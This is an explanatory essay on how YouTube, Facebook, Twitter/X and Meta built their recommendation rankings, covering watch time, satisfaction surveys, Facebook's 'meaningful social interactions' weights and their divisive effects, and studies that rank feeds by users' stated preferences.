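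*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system that predicts both engagement and satisfaction, including likes, dismissals and ratings, for each candidate video. It then multiplies the weighted predictions together. In a weighted sum, a very long predicted viewing time can make up for a poor predicted rating. Multiplication makes this harder, because a prediction close to zero pulls down the whole score.

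Engagement and satisfaction can conflict, and a single network that predicts both may do worse at each. YouTube's engineers therefore split part of the network into several "experts" and had each prediction use its own mix of them. In live tests, the version with eight experts raised viewing time by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07% compared with a smaller standard network. A standard network as large as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.10% and 1.89%, so increasing the size alone gave more than half of the gain in ratings.

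The paper also deals with people's tendency to click whatever is at the top of a list. A small side network learns how much position matters, and the system leaves position out when it ranks new videos. This raised engagement by 0.24% and partly addresses the complaint that recommenders learn from their own past choices.

These results show that better prediction can improve both kinds of measure at once, but not how much viewing time YouTube would give up for more satisfied viewers. Engineers set the weights by hand, and the paper does not report them.

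### Asking viewers what was worth watching

In *You know what's cool?* (2017), Goodrow celebrated the billion hours of watch time as a measure of how much people enjoyed the videos. But in 2021 he wrote for YouTube that not all watch time is equal, and admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

YouTube had started using satisfaction surveys by then. Stray dates this to 2015, while *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) cites a spokeswoman as saying that the recommender began to "focus on satisfaction" in 2016. The survey asks viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model trained on the available answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the video.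 YouTube checks the model against answers held back from training.

To see what this changes, suppose the system is choosing among four videos for a boxing fan who has also watched a few conspiracy films. In this simplified example, valued watch time is expected watch time multiplied by the chance of a high rating.

| Video | Chance of a click | Seconds watched if clicked | Expected watch time | Chance of 4–5 stars | Valued watch time |
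|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading fight video | 10% | 20 | 2.0 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Real fight footage | 4% | 300 | 12.0 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Late-night clip compilation | 3% | 720 | 21.6 | 25% | 5.4 |
| Flat-earth film | 2% | 900 | 18.0 | 90% | 16.2 |

Ranking by clicks favors the misleading video, while ranking by watch time favors the compilation. The survey moves the real footage ahead of the compilation, which people tend to regret watching. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the survey records System 2's judgment of what System 1 watched. But it also puts the flat-earth film first, because the people who watch such films like them.

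YouTube acknowledges this problem and gives flat-earth videos as an example. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw about Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also react negatively for reasons unrelated to the video, as when users mass-disliked YouTube's review of 2018 to protest the company's policies.

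The surveys have weaknesses too. YouTube says it receives millions of responses a week, which is few compared with the billion hours people watch each day. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop of researchers and platform staff, notes that too many surveys put people off answering and that some kinds of people answer more than others. YouTube's check on held-back answers doesn't solve this, because it only tests whether the model can predict the answers of people who respond.

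Stray's main objection is that YouTube has not published the results of using satisfaction surveys. The surveys presumably helped YouTube increase satisfaction, but the company has not said by how much, or whether people who are more satisfied with individual videos are also more satisfied with their lives. Meta and Twitter have also tried survey-based rankings, and some of the numbers from that work are public.

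### Demoting borderline videos

YouTube stopped relying on viewers' reactions for some videos. In January 2019, more than two years after Zunger's proposal, it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Examples included videos that promoted fake cures for serious illnesses or made false claims about the September 11 attacks. The change covered less than 1% of videos and began in the United States. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to their channels' subscribers.

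Human evaluators use public guidelines to judge whether each video in a sample is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or harmful. YouTube trains a model to imitate these judgments and applies it to the rest of the site. For news, a similar process promotes sources that evaluators consider authoritative. This part of the system is deliberately paternalistic, since YouTube will demote a video even for someone who would have given it five stars.

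YouTube reports that this cut by 70% the time people in the United States spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By 2021, it said borderline recommendations accounted for well below 1% of viewing, and its goal was under 0.5% of all views. If viewing time is proportional to views, 0.5% would still be 5 million hours a day.

The 70% figure is impressive, but it covers only views that came from recommendations, not from subscriptions, searches or links on other sites. It also depends on YouTube's own classification. If the model that demotes borderline videos also counts them, any it misses will still be recommended and won't be counted.

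### Did recommendations lead viewers to extreme material?

A common criticism of YouTube in these years was that its recommender led ordinary viewers, step by step, to extreme political videos. Ranking by engagement would favor such videos if they hold people's attention. According to two of Bloomberg's sources, around early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. This suggests a large audience, but we can't tell from it whether recommendations created that audience or whether these people would have found the videos anyway.

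YouTube replies that borderline videos are not more engaging than others on average, and that most viewers don't want them. It also points to independent research. The Partnership on AI's reading list includes two of the best-known studies. Ledwich and Zaitsev sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups and traced where recommendations sent traffic. They found that recommendations favored mainstream news and led away from radical channels. But they studied recommendations for anonymous viewers, so their results can't rule out a personalized path to extreme videos.

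Hosseinmardi and colleagues avoided this problem by following the web browsing of more than 300,000 real Americans from 2016 to 2019, both on YouTube and elsewhere. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience, and their tastes on YouTube resembled their tastes on the rest of the web. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right content. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues later combined browsing data with surveys in a study of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through outside links, and non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them.

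The claim that YouTube routinely turned typical viewers into extremists is therefore probably false. The evidence is weaker for the period before 2019, when YouTube began demoting borderline videos. Only the study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues covers those years, and it observed what people watched without comparing them with similar people who had no recommendations. A low average effect also doesn't rule out serious effects on a small share of viewers, which could still be many people on a service of this size. Recommending more of the same to committed subscribers may also matter, even if it converts nobody.

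### What YouTube says it optimizes now

In February 2026, Goodrow had to defend the billion-hour goal at a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. Dawn reported that he testified, "YouTube is not designed to maximize time." Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, reports that he described the goal as a measure of value to users. The plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price.

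Guides for creators describe the current system similarly. Pritchard (2026) reports in *YouTube Algorithm 2026* that YouTube has confirmed it now prioritizes satisfaction over watch time. According to OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?*, the company says it wants people to feel that their time was well spent and to come back, and it combines clicks, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys, with weights that vary by person and device. Both guides are secondhand accounts of the company's statements, and nobody outside YouTube can check how much the surveys count.

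YouTube still sometimes uses engagement to report success. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said that a redesign of the desktop homepage, with larger thumbnails and fewer videos, had increased engagement with long videos (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views*).

Ranking by watch time made misleading titles less profitable, surveys picked up some of the viewing that people regret, and human evaluators caught some false claims that satisfied viewers had endorsed. All three methods are applied to one video at a time. A viewer could honestly give five stars to every video in a four-hour evening and still wish they had spent the evening differently. To detect this, YouTube would have to ask viewers about the whole evening, or better still the year, and compare their answers with those of people who watched less, but it has published no such comparison.

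## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its main feed, News Feed, would favor "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He cited research linking strong relationships to happiness, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Facebook's talk of well-being went further than YouTube's talk of satisfaction and responsibility when it began surveying its viewers. Outsiders know far more about this redesign than about any of YouTube's, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021.

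### A slogan with two meanings

Zuckerberg also promised to help make Facebook "time well spent", a phrase he took from a campaign against companies like his. In 2013 Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, gave a presentation on how small features such as push notifications and endless scrolling distract people on an enormous scale. The presentation spread through the company, and the Center for Humane Technology, which Harris went on to lead, traces the campaign to it. Harris left Google in 2016 to run a nonprofit called Time Well Spent. In Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017), he argued that Facebook and Google want people's attention, whatever their mission statements promise, and that a company's real goals can be found by looking at what it is beholden to.

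Newton (2018) explained in *‘Time well spent’ is shaping up to be tech’s next big debate* that Zuckerberg and Harris meant different things by the phrase. Zuckerberg meant that independent research would show that people value their time on Facebook and feel better about themselves afterward. Harris wanted companies to look at what they contribute to people's lives instead of measuring comments and shares. These aims overlap, but Facebook then built its new measure largely from comments and shares.

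Joe Edelman, who says he coined the phrase with Harris, proposed an alternative that starts from users' own values. Someone who values honesty, for example, may find it hard to be honest on Instagram if honest posts get fewer likes. Edelman wanted designers to look for settings where such a value is easier to live by, perhaps camping trips or writing groups, and work out which features of those settings help. He admitted that this would be very tricky. It would also be hard to express as a number that a ranking system could maximize. On the day Newton's column appeared, Facebook announced that friends could now watch and comment on a video together.

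That August, Facebook and Instagram introduced tools for tracking time in the apps, and Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* (2018) called "time well spent" a marketing strategy. Harris blamed advertising, arguing that a company that sells ads will always have a reason to maximize the time people spend, however it describes its goals.

### Active and passive use

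In December 2017, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke made their scientific case in *Hard Questions*, arguing that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. Passive use, or reading without interacting, tends to make people feel worse, while active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts, tends to make them feel better. The usual explanation is that passive users compare themselves with others and feel envy, while active users get support and a sense of connection.

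In one experiment, University of Michigan students who had to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who had to post or talk to friends on it. In a study Burke conducted with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in social support, depression and loneliness. The improvements were larger when the exchanges were with close friends, and broadcasting status updates to everyone wasn't enough to produce them.

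Other studies that Ginsberg and Burke cite don't fit the distinction between active and passive use well. In one, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, although liking a post is an interaction. In another, stressed students who scrolled through their own profiles for five minutes got a boost in self-affirmation, even though they were using Facebook passively.

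*These Researchers Are Trying to Keep Facebook Users From Feeling Depressed* (Abril, 2019) reported that Facebook's well-being team, a few dozen people, had surveyed users about their emotional reactions to the site and found that they felt better the more they interacted. The team could only make suggestions to management. Jennifer Grygiel of Syracuse University objected that no research inside the company can be truly independent while Zuckerberg controls it.

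Later research has given the active-passive hypothesis little support. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens, 2022) reviewed 40 survey-based studies published from 2017 to 2021. These contained 172 associations between active or passive use and either well-being (happiness, life satisfaction, positive mood) or ill-being (depression, negative mood). An association counted as support if it was in the direction the hypothesis predicted and was at least 0.10 in size, or 0.05 in studies that followed people over time.

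| Prediction | Associations that support it |
|---|---|
| More active use, more well-being | 22 of 56 (39%) |
| More active use, less ill-being | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| More passive use, less well-being | 7 of 46 (15%) |
| More passive use, more ill-being | 15 of 34 (44%) |

About a quarter of the associations (44 of 172) supported the hypothesis. Support required a correlation of only 0.10, which accounts for 1% of the differences between people.

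Inconsistent measurement may explain some of this. Researchers in 36 of the 40 studies measured active or passive use in a way unique to their study, and they disagreed on whether likes and comments count as active. Valkenburg and colleagues also point out that posting is supposed to help people because friends reply with support, but people receive that support by reading it, which is passive use.

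*Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, a larger analysis of 141 studies with about 145,000 participants, found much the same. Most of the correlations were below 0.10. Active use correlated with receiving more support online (0.34), but only weakly with greater well-being (0.15), and it also correlated with slightly more anxiety (0.12). Passive use correlated with more online support too (0.15).

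These averages hide large differences between people. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, about 46% of the adolescents felt better at moments when they had used social media passively, and 10% felt worse. The distinction between active and passive use may still be useful over short periods. Godard surveyed 495 young adults 21 times in a week for *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*. Active use was associated with feeling more connected to others on social media, passive use with feeling less connected, and feeling connected with a better mood. All of these associations varied significantly from person to person. In *Beyond Active-Passive*, Meier, Ellison and colleagues (2026) call the overall evidence "surprisingly inconsistent" and want researchers to study the messages people send and receive instead.

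Most of this research is correlational, so it can't rule out that Facebook could help people by getting them to interact more. But it suggests that the average gain would be small, and Burke and Kraut's study suggests that it would come mainly from exchanges with close friends. To produce that gain, Facebook needed a measure that could distinguish conversations between friends from arguments between strangers.

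### From a goal to a points system

Facebook already had a direct measure of what people found meaningful. The company told investors on an earnings call, quoted by Stray, that for years it had asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, on or off the platform. But a panel that size couldn't rank posts for two billion people, so Facebook needed a substitute based on behavior.

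Facebook built its measure of "meaningful social interactions" in a little over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from December 2017 on how staff chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many saw little value in having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments in which Facebook had given some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what would get them to post more. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noticed that the note does not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

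For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. Reaction emojis, such as "love" or "angry", and reshares without added text were worth 5 each. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment was significant if it had roughly five or more different words. Accounts differ on the points for event invitations. Metz gives 15 for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

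We can use these weights and some invented counts to compare a friend's photo with a divisive article that strangers are arguing about. We assume that interactions between friends keep their full value.

| | Friend's photo | Divisive article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 60 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Reaction emojis (5 points) | 4 → 20 | 50 → 250 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 8 → 240 | 40 → 1,200 |
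| Total | 320 | 1,470 |
| Closeness multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Final points** | **320** | **441** |

The argument still scores higher after Facebook reduces its score by 70%. The formula accounts for how close people are, as the survey respondents wanted, but not for what they write, so a comment like "You people make me sick" earns 30 points because it is long enough.

Facebook was fairly open about the general approach. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, said the system would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. He warned publishers that posts people don't react to or comment on could lose the most distribution. He also said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. However, an article that provokes arguments can draw comments without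 asking for them.

### The drop in time spent

Three weeks after the announcement, Facebook reported that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a drop of roughly 5%, or about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. In the passage that Stray quotes, the company attributed the drop to updates to video recommendations and other quality changes in the last quarter of 2017, before the January announcement. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018), however, attributed it to the new ranking. Facebook's fourth-quarter revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier.

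The effect of MSI itself on time spent is unclear. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. But according to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at News Feed during 2018. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook and read more of the feed. In both accounts, the change was good for business because it increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

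Zuckerberg had presented the change as a sacrifice, but staff also saw it as a remedy for a decline that worried them. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. A team that studied the decline never established the cause, though it suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from ordinary people. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. This reasoning is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that a user's reflective self decides whether to return, and the risk of losing users gave Facebook a commercial reason to care about their well-being.

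### Rewarding divisive posts

Some of the change worked as intended. Facebook found that content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and that users found it more meaningful. But when its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That fall Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking was rewarding his company's most divisive work. A post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

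Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, though Breitbart's fell by 46% and that of Topix, a site for local forums, by 53%. But in November of that year a Facebook researcher checked his claim and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

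Political parties complained too. In an internal April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

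Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and the 80% figure is one team's estimate. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and the incentive they described follows from the weights. Other evidence of a political effect is weaker. A digital security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed the fall 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could explain the rise.

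Publishers and political parties made more misleading posts once they saw what Facebook's ranking promoted, as YouTube's clickbait creators had done. Tests that compared groups of users for a few weeks before launch would therefore have missed much of the damage. The Goodhart examples with fixed posts leave out this effect, because in them a ranking system only selects from misleading posts that already exist.

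Facebook spokesman Andy Stone answered that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was right about that, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the change had harmed political and news content on Facebook. Another spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests before launch. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports a former employee's warning that the company's internal posting culture makes the documents easy to misinterpret.

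### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because of how strangers might react to it.

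In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. This is better evidence than the complaints, because Facebook changed one part of the formula and observed the result. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other content, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had come to think that the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics.

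The "angry" emoji took even longer to fix. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, follow its weight through the documents:

- In 2017, every reaction emoji counted as five likes.
- In 2018, Facebook cut them all to four.
- In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed giving different emojis different weights, and the company rejected the idea at the last minute.
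- In 2020, Facebook cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and then in September set "angry" to zero and "love" and "sad" to two.

After the last change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Facebook adjusted several other weights at about the same time, so that change may not explain all of the improvement. The angry emoji was also rare. People clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added up to only about 3% as many points as likes. The emoji's weight mattered for posts that attracted a lot of anger, but it can't have shaped most of the feed.

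Demotions had a more basic flaw, which was that a harmful post could keep its place at the top of the feed even after losing half its score. Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that some reached a billion. Live video, which Mosseri had recommended as a good way to start discussions, could get a weight of up to 600, which helped several low-quality videos go viral very quickly. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

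### Posts that are "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook tried asking users whether particular posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Users were more likely to rate posts bad when those posts had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and used it to demote posts.

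The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to a summary of the experiments, the results were good except for this fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but it did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

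The survey did not cover whether posts were bad for the people who saw them, so it doesn't show that people want what is bad for them. Someone can enjoy a post, come back for more, and still think the world would be better without it, just as a driver can enjoy a car and dislike traffic. If users felt this way, the fall in visits might reflect a real loss to them as well as to Facebook, in exchange for a benefit to everybody else. Neither engagement nor a survey of personal satisfaction would measure that benefit.

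Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the reporters' sources had no decision-making authority. His statement is compatible with the reported events, since the metric that fell in the first test was visits and Facebook went ahead with the second version.

A temporary measure that month had a similar purpose. After the US election, Facebook gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

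### Back to video

MSI began to lose its central role because it stopped increasing visits. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India and that recommending more video could make up for the loss. By the end of September, the company was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had justified the change to MSI by saying that passive consumption, particularly of video, was worse for people than interacting with one another.

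Meta has since gone much further in that direction with Reels, its short-video feed. When Mosseri introduced MSI, he told CNN that Facebook was slightly overvaluing the time people spent and undervaluing their interactions. He later took charge of Instagram, whose engineers have since added the term that favors long predicted viewing times. The formula now includes viewing time again, as a means of increasing visits, and mostly no longer reflects the idea that one kind of use is better for people than another.

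### The aim, the measure and the incentives

Harris's explanation, that advertising makes this outcome inevitable, fits several of these decisions. Facebook weakened the "bad for the world" model when visits fell, held back the wider fix for reshares, and moved away from MSI when public content increased visits more. The explanation fits the "angry" emoji less well. Setting its weight to zero apparently did Facebook no harm, so a company that cared only about engagement could have done it as soon as somebody proposed it, but Facebook took more than a year.

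The delay had more to do with a reluctance to judge between emotions. Staff who objected to demoting anger had reasonable arguments, for instance that angry posts may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Equal weights were also a judgment, though they looked neutral, and they applied to billions of people at once. In Myanmar, according to an internal note, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, while the formula counted it as a meaningful interaction.

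The aim was vague but reasonable. People found posts from those close to them more meaningful, and Facebook could have stayed closer to its own research by counting only exchanges between friends and excluding activity further down a chain of reshares. That would probably have produced far fewer points. Facebook instead chose a measure that counted hostility as connection, which led to most of the damage its staff described.

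Incentives then made the mistake hard to correct. Facebook had introduced MSI as an alternative to chasing engagement, but by April 2020 it would not allow a proposal to reduce misinformation to lower MSI.

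## Ranking by what users say they want

Facebook asked people what they found meaningful, then ranked posts by a formula based on comments and reactions. A platform could use the answers more directly by predicting how each user would rate each post and ranking posts by the predicted rating. YouTube does some of this with its star ratings but has published few results. Academic researchers and Meta have since published much more, which gives some idea of how different such a feed would be and what platforms do when users' answers conflict with engagement.

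### How Twitter users rated their own feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a non-personalized feed that shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order.

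For each tweet, participants said what emotions the author expressed, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome typically varies. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD moves an average case to about the 68th percentile, and a rise of 0.06 SD moves it to about the 52nd.

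| Effect of engagement ranking | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

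Engagement ranking showed people much angrier tweets than their own choices of whom to follow would have. GPT-4's ratings of the emotions and hostility in the tweets showed a similar pattern, so participants probably weren't just misreading tweets they disliked. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and calmer, since platforms test whether their rankings retain users. It did make them slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

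The bottom row shows that people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, a better result than critics of engagement might expect. However, they liked its political tweets less than the newest ones from accounts they followed. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so anyone looking only at behavior would have missed the problem with political tweets. The results also fit Lerman's argument that a system trained on quick reactions will show people more anger than they endorse on reflection.

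*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) later found a related gap between users' values and those that X's ranking promoted. The researchers asked 715 American users of X which of 19 values, including tradition and caring, mattered to them, and used a language model to label the values in posts. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

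Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but replied to posts that matched much less well, perhaps because they were arguing. Twitter's earlier ranking, which weighted replies much more heavily than likes, would then have shown these users more posts like the ones they argued with. The explanation is plausible but rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

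### Ranking the same tweets by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical feed from each participant's stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. They then selected the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated, breaking ties at random.

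The researchers built this feed from users' stated preferences, so it was bound to do well on them. More informatively, it also had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness.

However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also contained fewer tweets of any kind from the other side, and it didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side. Apparently, people want to see fewer attacks on their own side, but many of them don't mind attacks on their opponents.

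This result is a problem for the idea that reflection corrects impulsive biases. Deliberate choices, which Kleinberg and colleagues attribute to System 2, can be partisan too. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Favoring one's own political side may be a more deliberate choice than favoring one's own race.

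A fairly simple fix may be to change how ties are broken. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. Breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more from their own side. This requires the platform to decide that hostility is bad even when users don't mind it, much as Facebook did when it demoted posts that were "bad for the world".

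These results come from reordering about twenty tweets, half of which engagement ranking had chosen. With thousands of tweets to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and nobody could write new tweets to suit the new ranking.

### Meta's survey of Reels viewers

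Participants in the Twitter audit rated every tweet. A platform can't ask its users to rate every post, so it has to learn from a few answers. In January 2026, Meta described how it does this for Facebook Reels with its User True Interest Survey model.

Each day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Since some groups answer more often than others, Meta weights the answers. For example, if light users answered half as often as heavy users, each light user's answer could count twice. Weighting corrects only for differences that Meta can measure, and other differences also affect who is willing to answer.

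Meta then turns each answer into a yes or no and trains a small model to predict it. The small model's main inputs are predictions the large ranking model already makes, such as the chance that this person will like or share the video. The large model has already learned from a huge amount of behavior, so the small one mostly has to learn which combinations of predictions go with a yes. For instance, a long predicted viewing time with little chance of a like or share might indicate a video that people watch without much interest.

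Finally, Meta adds the predicted answer to the ranking formula, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to find candidate videos that suit the user's interests.

Before this, Meta inferred people's interests with simple rules. It reports that the new model raised precision (the share of predicted matches that are real) from 48.3% to 63.2%, recall (the share of real matches that the model finds) from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. Out of 1,000 videos, that gives roughly:

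| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos predicted to match | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted matches that were real | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Random picks would have been right 39% of the time, so the old rules were not much better than chance. The new model is clearly better, though more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

In live tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4% and low ones fell 6.84%. Total engagement rose 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's rules fell 0.34%. The better ratings are encouraging, but they presumably come from the same survey that Meta trained the model to predict. They don't measure whether people were happier, at the end of an evening, to have opened Facebook.

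Meta also says that every use of the model it describes improved retention, so in these tests the company never had to choose between following its users' answers and keeping up their visits. It had faced that choice in 2020 with the "bad for the world" model, and weakened the model when visits fell.

A video can match people's interests without being good for them. Videos about extreme dieting may closely match the interests of someone with an eating disorder, and answering Meta's question honestly would bring that person more of them. The survey is better at identifying videos people watch idly than videos that interest them but don't benefit them.

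### Choosing a question that predicts return

Meta has also tested a question that comes closer to asking about benefit. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions about recommended videos. The questions were whether the video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The paper calls the last of these retentive relevance. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

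The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would come back the next day. They started with a model that used the person's behavior over the previous 28 days, their activity that day and some other information. They then added the answers to one question at a time.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
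| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Unsurprisingly, people who say they will come back tend to do so. Some of them may be reporting a habit rather than judging the video. The behavioral data accounts for part of that habit, but probably not all of it.

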